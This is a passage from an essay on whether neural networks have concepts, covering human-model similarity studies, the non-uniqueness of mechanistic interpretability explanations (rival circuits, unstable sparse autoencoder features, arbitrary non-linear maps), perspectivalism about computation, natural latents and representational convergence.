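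Models that take images don't necessarily process them as people do either. The University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026) reports that, in clinical vision tests, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini recognised objects very well but were bad at comparing line lengths or unfamiliar shapes. In *Human and machine perception of material similarities*, GPT-4o and people agreed on 47% of choices about which materials were similar, compared with 33% expected by chance. A model can therefore name a wooden footbridge correctly without representing its shape and surface as a person would.

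### Compression and meaning

A concept groups different things together, which saves effort but loses detail. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Tokens to Thoughts* that language models lose more detail than people do. They compared more than 40 models with the results of classic experiments, including Rosch's, on 1,049 items in 34 categories.

The researchers first grouped the models' vectors with k-means, which puts nearby points together. The groups broadly matched human categories, scoring about 0.55 on average at each model's best layer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. BERT, an old and small model, scored 0.60. The researchers then tested typicality, for example whether the vector for "bird" is closer to the vector for "robin" than to the vector for "penguin". For most models, the correlation between this closeness and people's typicality ratings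 was below 0.2.

To compare efficiency, Shani and colleagues gave each way of grouping items a score, where lower is better:

L = complexity + distortion

complexity = log₂ n − (1/n) Σ n_c log₂ n_c

Here *n* is the number of items and n_c is the number in each group. Complexity is the amount of information, in bits, that an item's group gives about which item it is. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its group. The groups from the models' vectors always scored better than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models tend towards statistically compact groups, while people keep "inefficient" categories that are more useful.

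But k-means forms groups by reducing distortion, which gives its groups an advantage on this measure. Suppose a model's vectors lie on a line, with robin at 0, penguin at 4, trout at 5 and salmon at 6. Dividing them into birds and fish gives a complexity of 1 and a distortion of 2.125, for a total of about 3.1. K-means would put the robin by itself and the penguin with the fish, for a total of about 1.3. The k-means grouping gets the lower, better total because the procedure looks for tight groups, and it would do so even if the model could correctly identify a penguin as a bird.

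Shani and colleagues' result on typicality doesn't have this problem, but it depends on which vectors they used. Their main test used the fixed vectors that a model assigns to tokens before any layer processes them. The Llama study used vectors that the model built from whole definitions, and these predicted many fine distinctions. Shani and colleagues have therefore shown that human typicality is hard to find in the geometry of single words, but they haven't shown that models lack it.

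### Concepts that people lack

A network might also have concepts that people don't. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs so slightly that people would barely notice, but enough to change a network's answer, for example from "dog" to "cat". They labelled each picture with the new answer and trained a second network on these pictures alone. To a person, almost all the labels would look wrong. Yet the second network did much better than chance on ordinary photographs of cats and dogs. So the faint patterns do help to distinguish cats from dogs, even though people barely notice them.

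Those patterns are features, and the experiment gives no evidence that the network can use them for anything except classifying pictures. They may be part of how it recognises cats, in which case they are unfamiliar evidence for a category people already have, not a new concept.

Such features may be common. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, broke down the similarity structure of each of 162 image models into 50 dimensions and showed people the pictures that scored highest on a sample of them. People could find no common theme in 78% of the dimensions most peculiar to one model, compared with 4% of those that recurred most across models. Yet the peculiar dimensions contributed just as much to a model's similarity structure. Some may be mixtures of simpler features, since the method can't separate features that a model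 stores in superposition.

Chess gives a better example of a concept that people could acquire. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, four grandmasters studied AlphaZero's new concepts and got better at solving positions that the researchers had chosen as prototypes of each concept. The researchers conclude that such knowledge is new to people but that they can learn it. The group was very small, and better moves don't prove that the players acquired the same concept as AlphaZero, since a related idea of their own could have led them to the same moves. Fodor could add that grandmasters already have many chess concepts and may have built the new ones from those.

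New words might help. Labels made it easier for people to tell the two kinds of alien apart, and a name for a chess pattern would let players discuss it and correct one another's use of the name. To learn the name, people would need a set of examples that taught them to apply it to new cases by themselves. We could also name the faint patterns in the photographs, much as we have a word for ultraviolet light, which we can't see, but we would have to rely on a network or some other instrument to tell us when the word applied. Most of us already depend on experts in this way when we talk about enriched uranium.

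People saw no theme in some of the dimensions. A word for one of these would be less useful, unless we could infer something else from a picture's high score on it. Otherwise the word would only mean that a certain model groups those pictures together. Once people adopted a word, its meaning would depend partly on how they used it, and that use could come to differ from what the network's state had tracked.

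### Training networks to match people

Engineers can try to change a network's similarity structure when it differs from ours. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) reports that a linear transformation trained on people's odd-one-out choices made image models agree with people substantially more, including on pictures left out of that training. A linear transformation can only stretch, shrink and mix what is already in the vectors. In the example at the start of this section, changing the second system's weights from 1 and 2 to 2 and 1 would make it choose the pier without giving it any new information. So these models and people seem to differ partly in how much weight they give to information they share.

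Mahner and colleagues examined nine image models that had been further trained to match human similarity judgements. After this training, the models were better at predicting both human choices and activity in the visual cortex of macaques. In eight of the nine, the dimensions also became more like those of other image models.

Other projects use different training signals. *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) uses brain data in training and tests the result on odd-one-out choices. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) trains models to describe three objects, reason about them along dimensions taken from human behaviour, and then name the odd one out. A model could learn to produce such reasoning without changing how it represents the objects at other times, so it would be worth testing the similarities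 between its internal representations as well as its answers. Agreement with people after this kind of training is also less interesting as evidence, because the model did not reach it independently.

### What similarity shows about content

Even perfect agreement in similarity wouldn't settle what a network's states are about. Suppose three states lie at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from one another. They match the footbridge, the railway bridge and the pier as the first system represents them, but they match three villages along a straight road equally well. With thousands of items there are far fewer rival matches, but the distances still don't identify what the states represent. In these experiments, the researchers supply the link between states and things by giving the person and the model the same word or picture. A text model's similarities could also be exactly the same whether its states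 are about bridges or about the way people talk about bridges.

Differences in similarity don't prove a difference in content either. The Llama study mentions that people blind from birth learn about colour mostly by inference and know markedly different things about it than sighted people do. It would be odd to conclude that a blind gardener has no concept of flowers. In Millikan's terms, she has the same concept as a sighted gardener but a different conception, and an atomist would agree that the concept is the same. On a prototype theory, or one that takes sensory experience to be part of a concept, her concept differs somewhat, and a language model's differs more.

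Similarity is better evidence about how a system will extend what it learns. Suppose both systems from the first example learn that a footbridge closes in high winds. The first is more likely to expect the railway bridge to close too, and the second is more likely to expect the pier to close. Both may have concepts about bridges and still draw different conclusions from the same fact.

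## Does the evidence single out one explanation?

Similarities between concepts don't show how a network works, so researchers also intervene on its internal states. But several explanations may fit the results equally well. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. For example, if we know only that two weights multiply to 6, we can't tell whether they are 2 and 3 or 1 and 6. Similarly, an explanation of a network is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the criteria researchers use.

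### One network, two explanations

In the drawbridge example, let x₁ be 1 if the bridge is up and x₂ be 1 if the traveller is a ship. The traveller has to wait if exactly one of these is 1, which is the logical function XOR ("exclusive or"). Here is a network that computes it with four hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₄ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

output = ½h₁ + ½h₂ + ½h₃ − h₄

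The network answers "wait" if the output is above 0.25.

| Bridge | Traveller | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | Car | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Up | Car | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Down | Ship | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Up | Ship | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If we keep only h₁ and h₂, or only h₃ and h₄, and set the other units to zero, the output is 0.5 when the traveller has to wait and 0 otherwise, so every answer is still right. A researcher who found h₁ and h₂ would say that the network detects a car at a raised bridge or a ship at a lowered one, while one who found h₃ and h₄ would say that it computes whether at least one of "up" and "ship" is true, then rules out the case where both are. They would disagree about what the network represents, because only h₃ could stand for "at least one". The network does both calculations and adds the results, but neither researcher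 would learn this by checking that her pair of units gives the right answers.

Even a single pair can have several interpretations. If we count both 1 and 2 as "yes", h₃ means that at least one of the two is true. If we count only 1 as "yes", it means that exactly one is true, so h₃ already gives the answer to the problem. Both readings fit all four inputs, but an interchange intervention can distinguish them. Suppose we keep only h₃ and h₄, present a car at a raised bridge, and replace h₃ with its value for a ship at a raised bridge. The output becomes 1, so the answer is still "wait". This result fits "at least one", which is true of both inputs, but not "exactly one", which is false of the ship.

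### Counting the rivals

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such rivals in trained networks small enough for them to check every candidate. Their main example learned XOR with two hidden layers of three units each. They tested two strategies that researchers use on larger models:

- **Where-then-what:** find a circuit, meaning a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself, and then interpret it. The circuit's error is the share of inputs on which it disagrees with the whole network. An interpretation passes if each step it describes matches what the units compute.
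- **What-then-where:** propose an algorithm and then look for places in the network that carry its variables. The test is interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

| Question | Standard | Result for XOR |
|---|---|---|
| Is there only one circuit? | No errors | No, 85 circuits passed |
| Does a circuit have only one interpretation? | Every step matches | No, 535.8 passed per circuit on average |
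| Does only one algorithm fit? | Agreement on every swap | No, both of the candidates they tried fitted |
| Does an algorithm fit in only one place? | Agreement on every swap | No, each fitted in several places |

The first strategy produced 45,543 explanations, and the second produced 159. Méloux and colleagues report that the problem remained when they used larger networks, trained for different lengths of time, added noise or trained on several tasks at once.

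These totals partly depend on what counts as a different explanation. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they differ only in where they place the same algorithm. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that we can also always make a new circuit by adding a part that contributes nothing, unless we require the smallest circuit, which is impractical to find in general. But neither point explains why two different algorithms both passed every swap.

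Different networks can also learn the same behaviour in different ways. In *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), 30 networks learned to track whether a sequence had contained an odd or even number of 1s, which amounts to applying XOR repeatedly. All 30 were always right, but the smallest set of units that carried the running answer contained two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

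A 2026 follow-up, *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, examined when equivalent circuits arise in small networks. Wider hidden layers led to significantly more of them. Training methods that encourage sparsity, an obvious remedy, were only weakly related to uniqueness, and task complexity mattered much more. On simpler tasks, networks converged on one causal pathway but had more redundant circuits, so a long list of circuits may contain many versions of the same pathway.

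### Rival circuits in language models

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for rival circuits in GPT-2. In their main task, a sentence mentions two people and says that one of them gave something away, and the model has to name the other as the recipient. They found a set of connections that could do this with all other connections switched off, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from that set. The two sets contained 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, but both got every example right. They also found a set of just three connections, and could still find good alternatives after ruling out any one of the three.

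They conclude that a circuit is one valid way of performing a task and shouldn't be called *the* mechanism. However, removing either of the two large sets cut the model's accuracy to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing, even though more than 90% of the other set remained. So the two sets probably don't each perform the whole task independently in the full model. GPT-2 has more than 30,000 connections of this kind, so a search may find some that can perform the task alone but do something else in the full model.

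Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found more agreement. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that involved copying a repeated sequence, varying how common the tokens were. The circuits looked different, but connections found with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search with tokens of the same frequency also gave different circuits, so many of the differences probably came from the search. The researchers also trained small transformers that used different components for two rules, and their tests detected the difference.

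A concept doesn't need a unique circuit, since two circuits might both include the same state for France and differ only in how later layers use it. Rival circuits are a bigger problem if only one of them contains that state.

### Dictionaries that disagree

Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained them on the same activations from different random starting weights. In one part of Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with 131,000 latents shared only 30% of their features. The features varied more in autoencoders that directly limit the number of active latents than in the original kind, which uses a penalty to keep activations sparse. They conclude that the learned features are a useful way to divide up activations but shouldn't be treated as a complete list of the features the model uses.

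The features that recur seem to matter most. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. The unstable ones mostly responded to rare surface patterns, but they weren't just noise, because different dictionaries could find the same small region of activation space and divide it differently. For example, one dictionary might cover a circle of months with latents centred on January, April, July and October, and another with latents centred on February, May, August and November. Both would have found the circle, although no latent in one would match a latent in the other.

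The size of the dictionary also affects what it finds. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, inserted latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. When the researchers trained another autoencoder on the larger dictionary's directions, many of them broke down into combinations of latents like those in a smaller dictionary, so the larger dictionary didn't consist of basic units either. A latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, for instance, might break down into latents for bridges and San Francisco.

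Finding a latent for bridges in one dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model has a separate state for bridges. The evidence is stronger if the latent reappears in dictionaries with different starting points and sizes, though all these dictionaries are trained to favor sparse descriptions, which could lead them to make the same errors.

### When the map can be anything

To test an algorithm against a network, researchers need a map between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations. They might match each variable to certain units, or more generally to certain directions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be as complicated as we like. They proved that any algorithm for a task can then be a causal abstraction of any network, under five assumptions:

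1. The possible inputs can be listed, even if the list never ends, as with texts.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some activations that would produce it.
4. The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

A map φ turns the activation vector *h* into new coordinates, some of which stand for the variable of interest. To intervene, a researcher replaces those coordinates with the ones from a source input and converts the result back:

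h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h), with the variable's coordinates taken from φ(h_source))

Because each input produces different activations, a complicated enough map can work like a lookup table. It can identify both inputs, look up the answer the algorithm would give after the swap, and supply activations that produce that answer. Suppose a network computes *a* + *b* + *c* by first adding *b* and *c*. If each layer still distinguishes all the inputs, some map will make the network match an algorithm that first adds *a* and *b*, because the map itself supplies the algorithm's answers.

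The theorem only proves that such maps exist, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn them. They used Pythia models and the same kind of task about names, with an algorithm that checks the order of the names. Complicated maps matched the algorithm perfectly even in models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, one such map fitted almost perfectly throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only at about step 3,000. A linear map came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. But the complicated maps failed on names that weren't in their training data.

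If researchers allowed maps of this kind, they could find a variable for bridges in a network that had learned nothing about bridges. Perfect agreement after every swap would then be no evidence that the network had the concept.

### Ways to narrow the choice

The simplest remedy is to allow only linear maps. The theorem doesn't apply to them, and if one works, later layers can easily read the variable. But a linear map can miss a concept that the network represents in another way, so requiring one assumes part of what a researcher might want to test. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to balance a map's simplicity against its accuracy, and found that linear maps sometimes made a network match an algorithm more often than the network solved the task by itself. Testing maps on new inputs would also help, because such tests exposed the maps that depended on particular names. For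 a claim about BRIDGE, those inputs should include kinds of bridge, wordings and tasks the researcher didn't use to find the state.

Stricter criteria can also eliminate rival explanations. If h₁ and h₂ were the whole mechanism in the drawbridge network, we could present a car at a raised bridge, set h₁ to zero, its value for a car at a lowered bridge, and the network would answer that the car can go. The full network still answers "wait", because h₃ and h₄ also support that answer. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) adds that a circuit should be consistent across examples of a task and specific to that task. A "bridge circuit" that also appears when the model does arithmetic tells us little about its concept of bridges. In the paper's tests, circuits made of whole attention heads and layers were consistent but not specific.

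*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows why the choice of test matters. In a small Qwen model, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer to questions about capitals by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the selected neurons had a similar effect on new questions. But replacing their activations with those from other questions about capitals changed almost nothing, because the neurons behaved nearly the same way on every question. They helped the model answer "Paris", but Yavuz found no evidence that they carried information about Paris. On questions that needed two steps, Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of a group of 12 neurons. The full group changed the model's preferred answer in 28 cases, and in 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it too.

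More tests make it less likely that a supposed concept is an artefact of one method, but they require a lot of resources and may still not single out one explanation. The requirement that a circuit be as small as possible is also ambiguous. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of minimality, using a small network in which some components cancel each other out. Removing one of a cancelling pair can change the output even though removing both does not, so a circuit may not be the smallest possible even if no single component can be removed. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, an online post on small networks, reports that counterfactual tests narrowed the choice of circuit but did not determine which connections belonged to it. It suggests studying the weights as well as the activations.

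Explaining the whole model would also narrow the choice, since an explanation of one behaviour has to fit only that behaviour. If a proposed state for bridges accounted for translation, route planning and riddles together, that would be better evidence of a reusable concept than accounting for just one of them. Parameter decomposition, which splits up a network's weights, is a step towards explaining whole models. But nobody has completely explained a large language model, and Méloux and colleagues didn't find a unique explanation even for small networks trained on several tasks.

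In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) suggest that researchers state what quantity they want to know, which interventions they can make, and which explanations their evidence can't distinguish (an equivalence class). They also follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl in distinguishing three kinds of claim: that A goes with B, that changing A changes B, and that changing A would have changed B in a particular case. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they judged that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported.

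A direction that can be used to detect and steer a model's talk about bridges carries information about bridges and gives some control over that talk. Joshi and colleagues think it takes more evidence to show that the direction is the variable the model itself uses for bridges, because the direction may mix several concepts. One method they describe learns from pairs of texts in which different concepts change. Under certain assumptions, it can recover those concepts, though not their order or scale. But if every pair that adds a bridge also adds a river, the method can't separate BRIDGE from RIVER. Researchers would need pairs in which one changes without the other, and would have to check that the method's assumptions hold for their model.

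Researchers can make a claim that holds under every explanation in an equivalence class without knowing which explanation is right. For example, if every explanation in the class includes a state for France that the model uses in several tasks, they can claim that the model has such a state. If only some of the explanations include it, they need further tests before making the claim.

Others think a unique explanation is unnecessary. Joshi and colleagues attribute to Neel Nanda and others the view that researchers should judge their methods by success on well-chosen practical tasks. Méloux and colleagues also accept that uniqueness may not matter if the aim is prediction or control. On this view, if engineers want to stop a model sending lorries to closed bridges, any explanation that reliably lets them do so is good enough. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on today's tests carries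 over to new situations only if the evidence has ruled out explanations that would fail there. The pragmatic view works fairly well if concepts are abilities, since reliable prediction across many situations is most of what we need. It works less well if concepts are representations, because two explanations can give equally good predictions and control when only one of them includes a state that represents bridges.

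## Can an explanation of a network's concepts be free of anyone's perspective?

An explanation is non-perspectival if its correctness doesn't depend on the interests, categories or viewpoint of whoever gives it. For example, the distance from York to Hull is the same for everyone, but whether Hull is too far to go for lunch depends on how far someone is willing to travel. Even if researchers found the only explanation of how a network represents bridges, it could still depend on their perspective, because they would have chosen to ask about bridges, decided which units to treat as one part, and said what that part was about.

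### Three kinds of dependence

An explanation can depend on a perspective because someone chooses what to explain, and nothing about the model makes one choice the right one. A researcher might ask why a model says that a lorry can cross a bridge, why it translates "bridge" as "pont", or why running it heats the room.

An explanation of a network's concepts can also depend on how someone marks out the network's parts and their functions. One researcher may divide a layer into neurons and another into directions. B, the state that responds to bridges, may cause the network to mention crossings and also use a little electricity, but we would call only the first effect its function.

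Finally, an explanation can depend on how someone assigns content to a direction. Two researchers might agree on which direction B is and on everything it does, yet disagree about whether it represents bridges or talk about bridges.

Choosing what to explain doesn't entail the other two kinds of dependence. Someone may ask why iron rusts because she owns an old car, but her reason for asking doesn't affect how iron reacts with oxygen and water. Coelho Mollo, in *Against Computational Perspectivalism*, calls perspectivalism innocuous if it is only the claim that people learn about the world through theories, instruments and interests. A stronger version is that we can never know how things are apart from a perspective, and the strongest is that, in some domain, there are no such facts. The fact that people choose which questions to ask supports only the innocuous version.

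### Mechanisms, patterns and glosses

Carl Craver defends a perspectival view of mechanisms. As Coelho Mollo describes it, the world contains a dense web of causes, and people pick mechanisms out of it by deciding which capacity to explain. For example, we divide a laptop into transistors and memory to explain how it computes, but into power sources, fans and parts that get hot to explain how it gives off heat. This much dependence on perspective is harmless, because both divisions capture real causes and only one or a few explanations are acceptable once we have chosen the capacity.

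Craver goes further, holding that nothing in the causal structure of the world determines what a thing is supposed to do, and that we talk about purposes because it is useful. If he is right, it may be a fact that a pier activated B and that the model then gave a driver bad advice, but not that B malfunctioned, because the standard that makes this a mistake would come from us. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to base B's content on its function.

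Joe Dewhurst applies Craver's approach to computation. He holds that a mechanism has the function of computing only when describing it that way helps explain something. On this view, almost any physical system computes something from some perspective, though its structure limits what we can say it computes.

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Daniel Dennett gave a partly realist account of patterns, in which a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than listing it item by item. He also argued that we often predict a system by taking the "intentional stance", which means treating it as having beliefs and goals and acting sensibly on them. On his view, the beliefs are real to the extent that treating the system this way captures a real pattern in what it does.

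Suppose we show a network 1,000 structures and record whether it calls each one a bridge. Listing the answers takes 1,000 bits. One interpreter proposes a simple rule that takes 56 bits to state and has 50 exceptions, which take about 282 bits to identify. Another proposes a more complicated rule that takes 200 bits to state but has only 20 exceptions, which take about 138 bits. Both descriptions total about 338 bits, much less than the full list, so both interpreters have found a real pattern, but they will disagree about which answers are mistakes. Dennett accepted that in such cases there may be no deeper fact about who is right.

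Researchers can look inside a network for such a fact. For instance, if the 50 exceptions all come from memorised phrases, that supports the simple rule as an account of how the network classifies everything else. Dennett could reply that beliefs needn't match internal parts, as in his chess program example. This reply works better for beliefs than for concepts, at least if concepts are representations.

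Frances Egan finds the dependence mainly in content. On her account, a computational theory of vision specifies the mathematical function that a mechanism computes, how the mechanism computes it, and why computing it helps the creature in its normal surroundings. The claim that a state represents an edge is a gloss that connects this mathematics to the ability we wanted to explain. If the same state responded to shadows in other surroundings, we would gloss it differently there. Similarly, researchers might usefully describe B as being about bridges when they study route planning and about bridge-talk when they study text prediction, without any change in the network.

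Egan's view fits interpretability research well, because researchers intervene on vehicles and would get the same results whatever they called those vehicles. But it implies that a mechanistic account of acquisition could explain only how the network acquired a useful state. Whether that state counts as the concept BRIDGE would depend partly on how we interpret it.

### Functions without an observer

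Coelho Mollo argues that perspectivalism about computation either turns into some other view or is implausible. He first distinguishes thin perspectives from thick ones. A thin perspective needs little more than someone's passing interest, as when a philosopher decides to treat a lamp as computing the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. A thick perspective includes a science's shared theories, methods and standards. It can exclude the lamp, because we learn nothing useful about the lamp by treating it as a computer. It can also allow for errors, as when someone presses "a" and a faulty word processor displays "s".

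Coelho Mollo then asks whether the standards of a thick perspective describe anything that exists independently of that perspective. If they do, the view is no longer a distinct kind of perspectivalism. If they don't, it is hard to see why describing a system as computing is so useful for predicting and controlling it. He also objects that computation can't be what makes observers able to observe if it exists only for observers.

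This circularity objection is weaker for artificial networks, because the perspective could come from people, who aren't products of the network's computation. The argument from usefulness applies better to these networks. Researchers can swap a model's representation of France for that of China and often predict its answers about capitals and languages, and something about the model must explain why these predictions succeed. However, Egan could say that the model's calculations explain it, so the argument doesn't refute her view of content.

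A realist about content therefore needs functions that don't depend on observers. Training may supply them through the kind of selection history that teleosemantics relies on. Whether errors on texts about bridges strengthened B depends on how those errors changed the weights, and a complete log would record those changes even if nobody read it.

Craver and the philosopher Schweizer object that such a history consists only of causes, so it contains no purposes. Coelho Mollo replies that the aim was to identify the causal facts that purposes consist in, so finding only causal facts is no objection. He doesn't claim to have fully defended natural purposes, but he thinks biology's successful use of them puts the burden of proof on sceptics. This argument is reasonable for hearts, but it supports functions in networks only indirectly.

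Even if B has a function, its history has to settle what B is about. We can test this by imagining that bridges had been different while the training text stayed the same. If B's only training was next-token prediction, that training would not have changed, which suggests that B's function was to track talk about bridges. If people had also compared the model's answers with actual bridges during training, different bridges would have changed the training. Neither result depends on anyone's interests. But a realist still has to defend using this test. Coelho Mollo and Millière would probably reject it, because they think prediction alone can sometimes select for tracking the world.

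### Are there explanations inside the network?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a trained network already contains explanations of its own behaviour, which researchers can extract. They use the term "ur-explanation" for the ideal explanation in terms of the network's learned internal structure. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that its steps match those of the ur-explanation. For example, if she says that a network computes *a* + *b* + *c* by first adding *a* and *b*, the activations in the relevant layer must match that step, and the output must match the final total.

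Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science to show that there is something to extract. Originally, the argument is that the success of our best scientific theories would be a miracle unless they were at least roughly true. Networks also make accurate predictions about new cases, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi infer that the networks' representations correspond to things in the world. They then apply the argument to researchers' explanations of networks. It would be a remarkable coincidence if an explanation correctly predicted the activations in every layer and the effects of interventions without roughly matching the ur-explanation.

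The argument gives good reason to think that successful networks contain real structure. It is weaker evidence that this structure represents the world, because the structure of text might be enough for predicting text. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that ur-explanations are unique, but their argument doesn't establish this. Their standard excludes some rival explanations that researchers have found, such as the two accounts of the drawbridge network that each ignored half its units. But a complete record of a network's calculations would match every activation perfectly, and they agree that such a record is usually too long to be a good explanation. The ur-explanation therefore has to be compressed, and there may be several equally good ways to compress the same activations.

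They also accept that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's theories and goals. Someone who uses a sparse autoencoder has already assumed that features are sparse and linear, and a guarantee of safety requires more precision than a rough attempt at steering. This dependence is mostly compatible with non-perspectival explanation, provided researchers state their choices. Whether three directions account for 95% of an effect doesn't depend on who chose that threshold, although the claim must include the method for measuring the effect.

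A correct explanation might also be impossible for people to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "alien concepts" to mean concepts that a machine relies on but nobody could translate into human terms. They conjecture that few or none are important to how networks behave, but leave the proof to others. If there are many, human limits would restrict which explanations we could find, but not which are correct.

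### When two agents must share a concept

If every agent that explained some data well had to use a particular variable, that variable would not belong to any one agent's perspective. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when an agent can be sure of this. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about some data but may explain it using different hidden variables, or latents. The data has at least two parts, X₁ and X₂. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

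1. Mediation: the parts are independent given Λ, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
2. Redundancy: each part is enough to recover Λ without the other.

They assume that Bob's latent meets the first condition, meaning that it fully accounts for the relation between the two parts. They prove that if Alice's latent is natural, Bob's latent determines it, so anyone who knew the value of Bob's could work out the value of hers. They also prove that only a natural latent is determined by every such latent Bob might use. If both latents are natural, each determines the other.

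If a coin of unknown bias gives 700 heads in a run of 1,000 flips, we should expect about 700 in a second run of 1,000. But if we already know that the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the first run doesn't help us predict the second, so the bias satisfies mediation. It satisfies redundancy only approximately, because each run gives an estimate of the bias, and for this coin the two estimates typically differ by about 0.02. The bias is therefore natural only up to roughly that precision.

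| Possible latent | Does it make the runs independent? | Does each run reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The bias | Yes | Approximately |
| Which side came up more often in the first run | No | Nearly always |
| The full record of the first run | Yes | Only the first run does |
| The bias and the year the coin was minted | Yes | No, neither run reveals the year |

Bob might think in terms of odds, such as 7 to 3, or remember the year as well as the bias, but his latent contains the bias either way. His latent could also be the full record of either run, since knowing either record makes the runs independent. Alice's latent is a function of Bob's in both of these cases only if it can be recovered from each run alone, so redundancy is necessary. Redundancy is also sufficient, because anything that can be recovered from each run is information the runs share, and any latent that makes them independent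 must contain all the information they share.

Wentworth and Lorell put numbers on a simpler variable, which side came up more often in a run of 1,000. They assume that every bias is equally likely beforehand. The two runs then disagree about this majority only about 2% of the time, and seeing one run leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. In the approximate version of the theorem, the uncertainty that remains once we know the bias is at most

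error in mediation + 2 × (error in redundancy) = 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits

The majority isn't a natural latent, because it doesn't make the runs independent. But the bias must still determine the majority almost completely, because the majority can usually be worked out from either run alone.

The theorem is a rare proof that two agents share a variable, but its assumptions are demanding. The agents have to make the same predictions about the data, which people and language models often don't. They also have to agree on how to divide the data into parts. If we treat each flip as a separate part, no part reveals much about the bias, so the bias no longer satisfies redundancy. An agent's interests could affect which division she uses, although they don't affect which latents are natural for that division. There also may not be a natural latent. An exact one exists only if each part determines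 the same value and the parts are otherwise independent.

Even when the theorem applies, it shows only that Bob's latent contains the information in Alice's variable, not that Bob uses it. If Bob is a network, it may store the information in a form that none of its later layers can read. The theorem also doesn't determine what the variable is about. Suppose the two parts are newspaper reports about a bridge, and both papers copied the same mistaken press release. Any latent that makes the reports independent has to include the contents of the release, but it may leave out whether the bridge was open.

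Wentworth and Lorell suggest that natural latents, where they exist, will often be found in different minds. A system with limited capacity that has to predict one part of the world from another would benefit from keeping only the information the two parts share. They present this as an intuition rather than a theorem.

### Do models converge?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that something like this is already happening. It reports that as image models and language models get larger, the ways they measure the distances between items become more similar. It proposes that models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which it compares to Plato's idea of an ideal reality. If this is right, a network's representation of bridges may depend more on the world than on the people who trained or interpreted the network.

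However, their theory makes the simplifying assumption that events and observations match one-to-one in every medium. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) points this out, and it calls the Platonic interpretation unmotivated, though it accepts that models are aligned. A photograph of a bridge may show rust that its caption leaves out, and the caption may give an opening date that can't be seen in the photograph.

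Some of the convergence may also come from how researchers measure similarity. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that larger models can look more alike even if their representations are unrelated. Wider layers raise some similarity scores by chance. Deeper models offer more pairs of layers to compare, so reporting the best match gives them an advantage. Gröger and colleagues estimate these effects by shuffling the data so that pictures no longer go with their own captions, and then recalculating the scores. They take as a threshold *t* a score that shuffled data rarely exceeds, and correct the original score *s* as follows, setting any negative result to zero:

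corrected score = (s − t) ÷ (1 − t)

If a pair of models scores 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5, the corrected score is only 0.2. When the best match between layers is reported, the best match in the shuffled data is calculated too.

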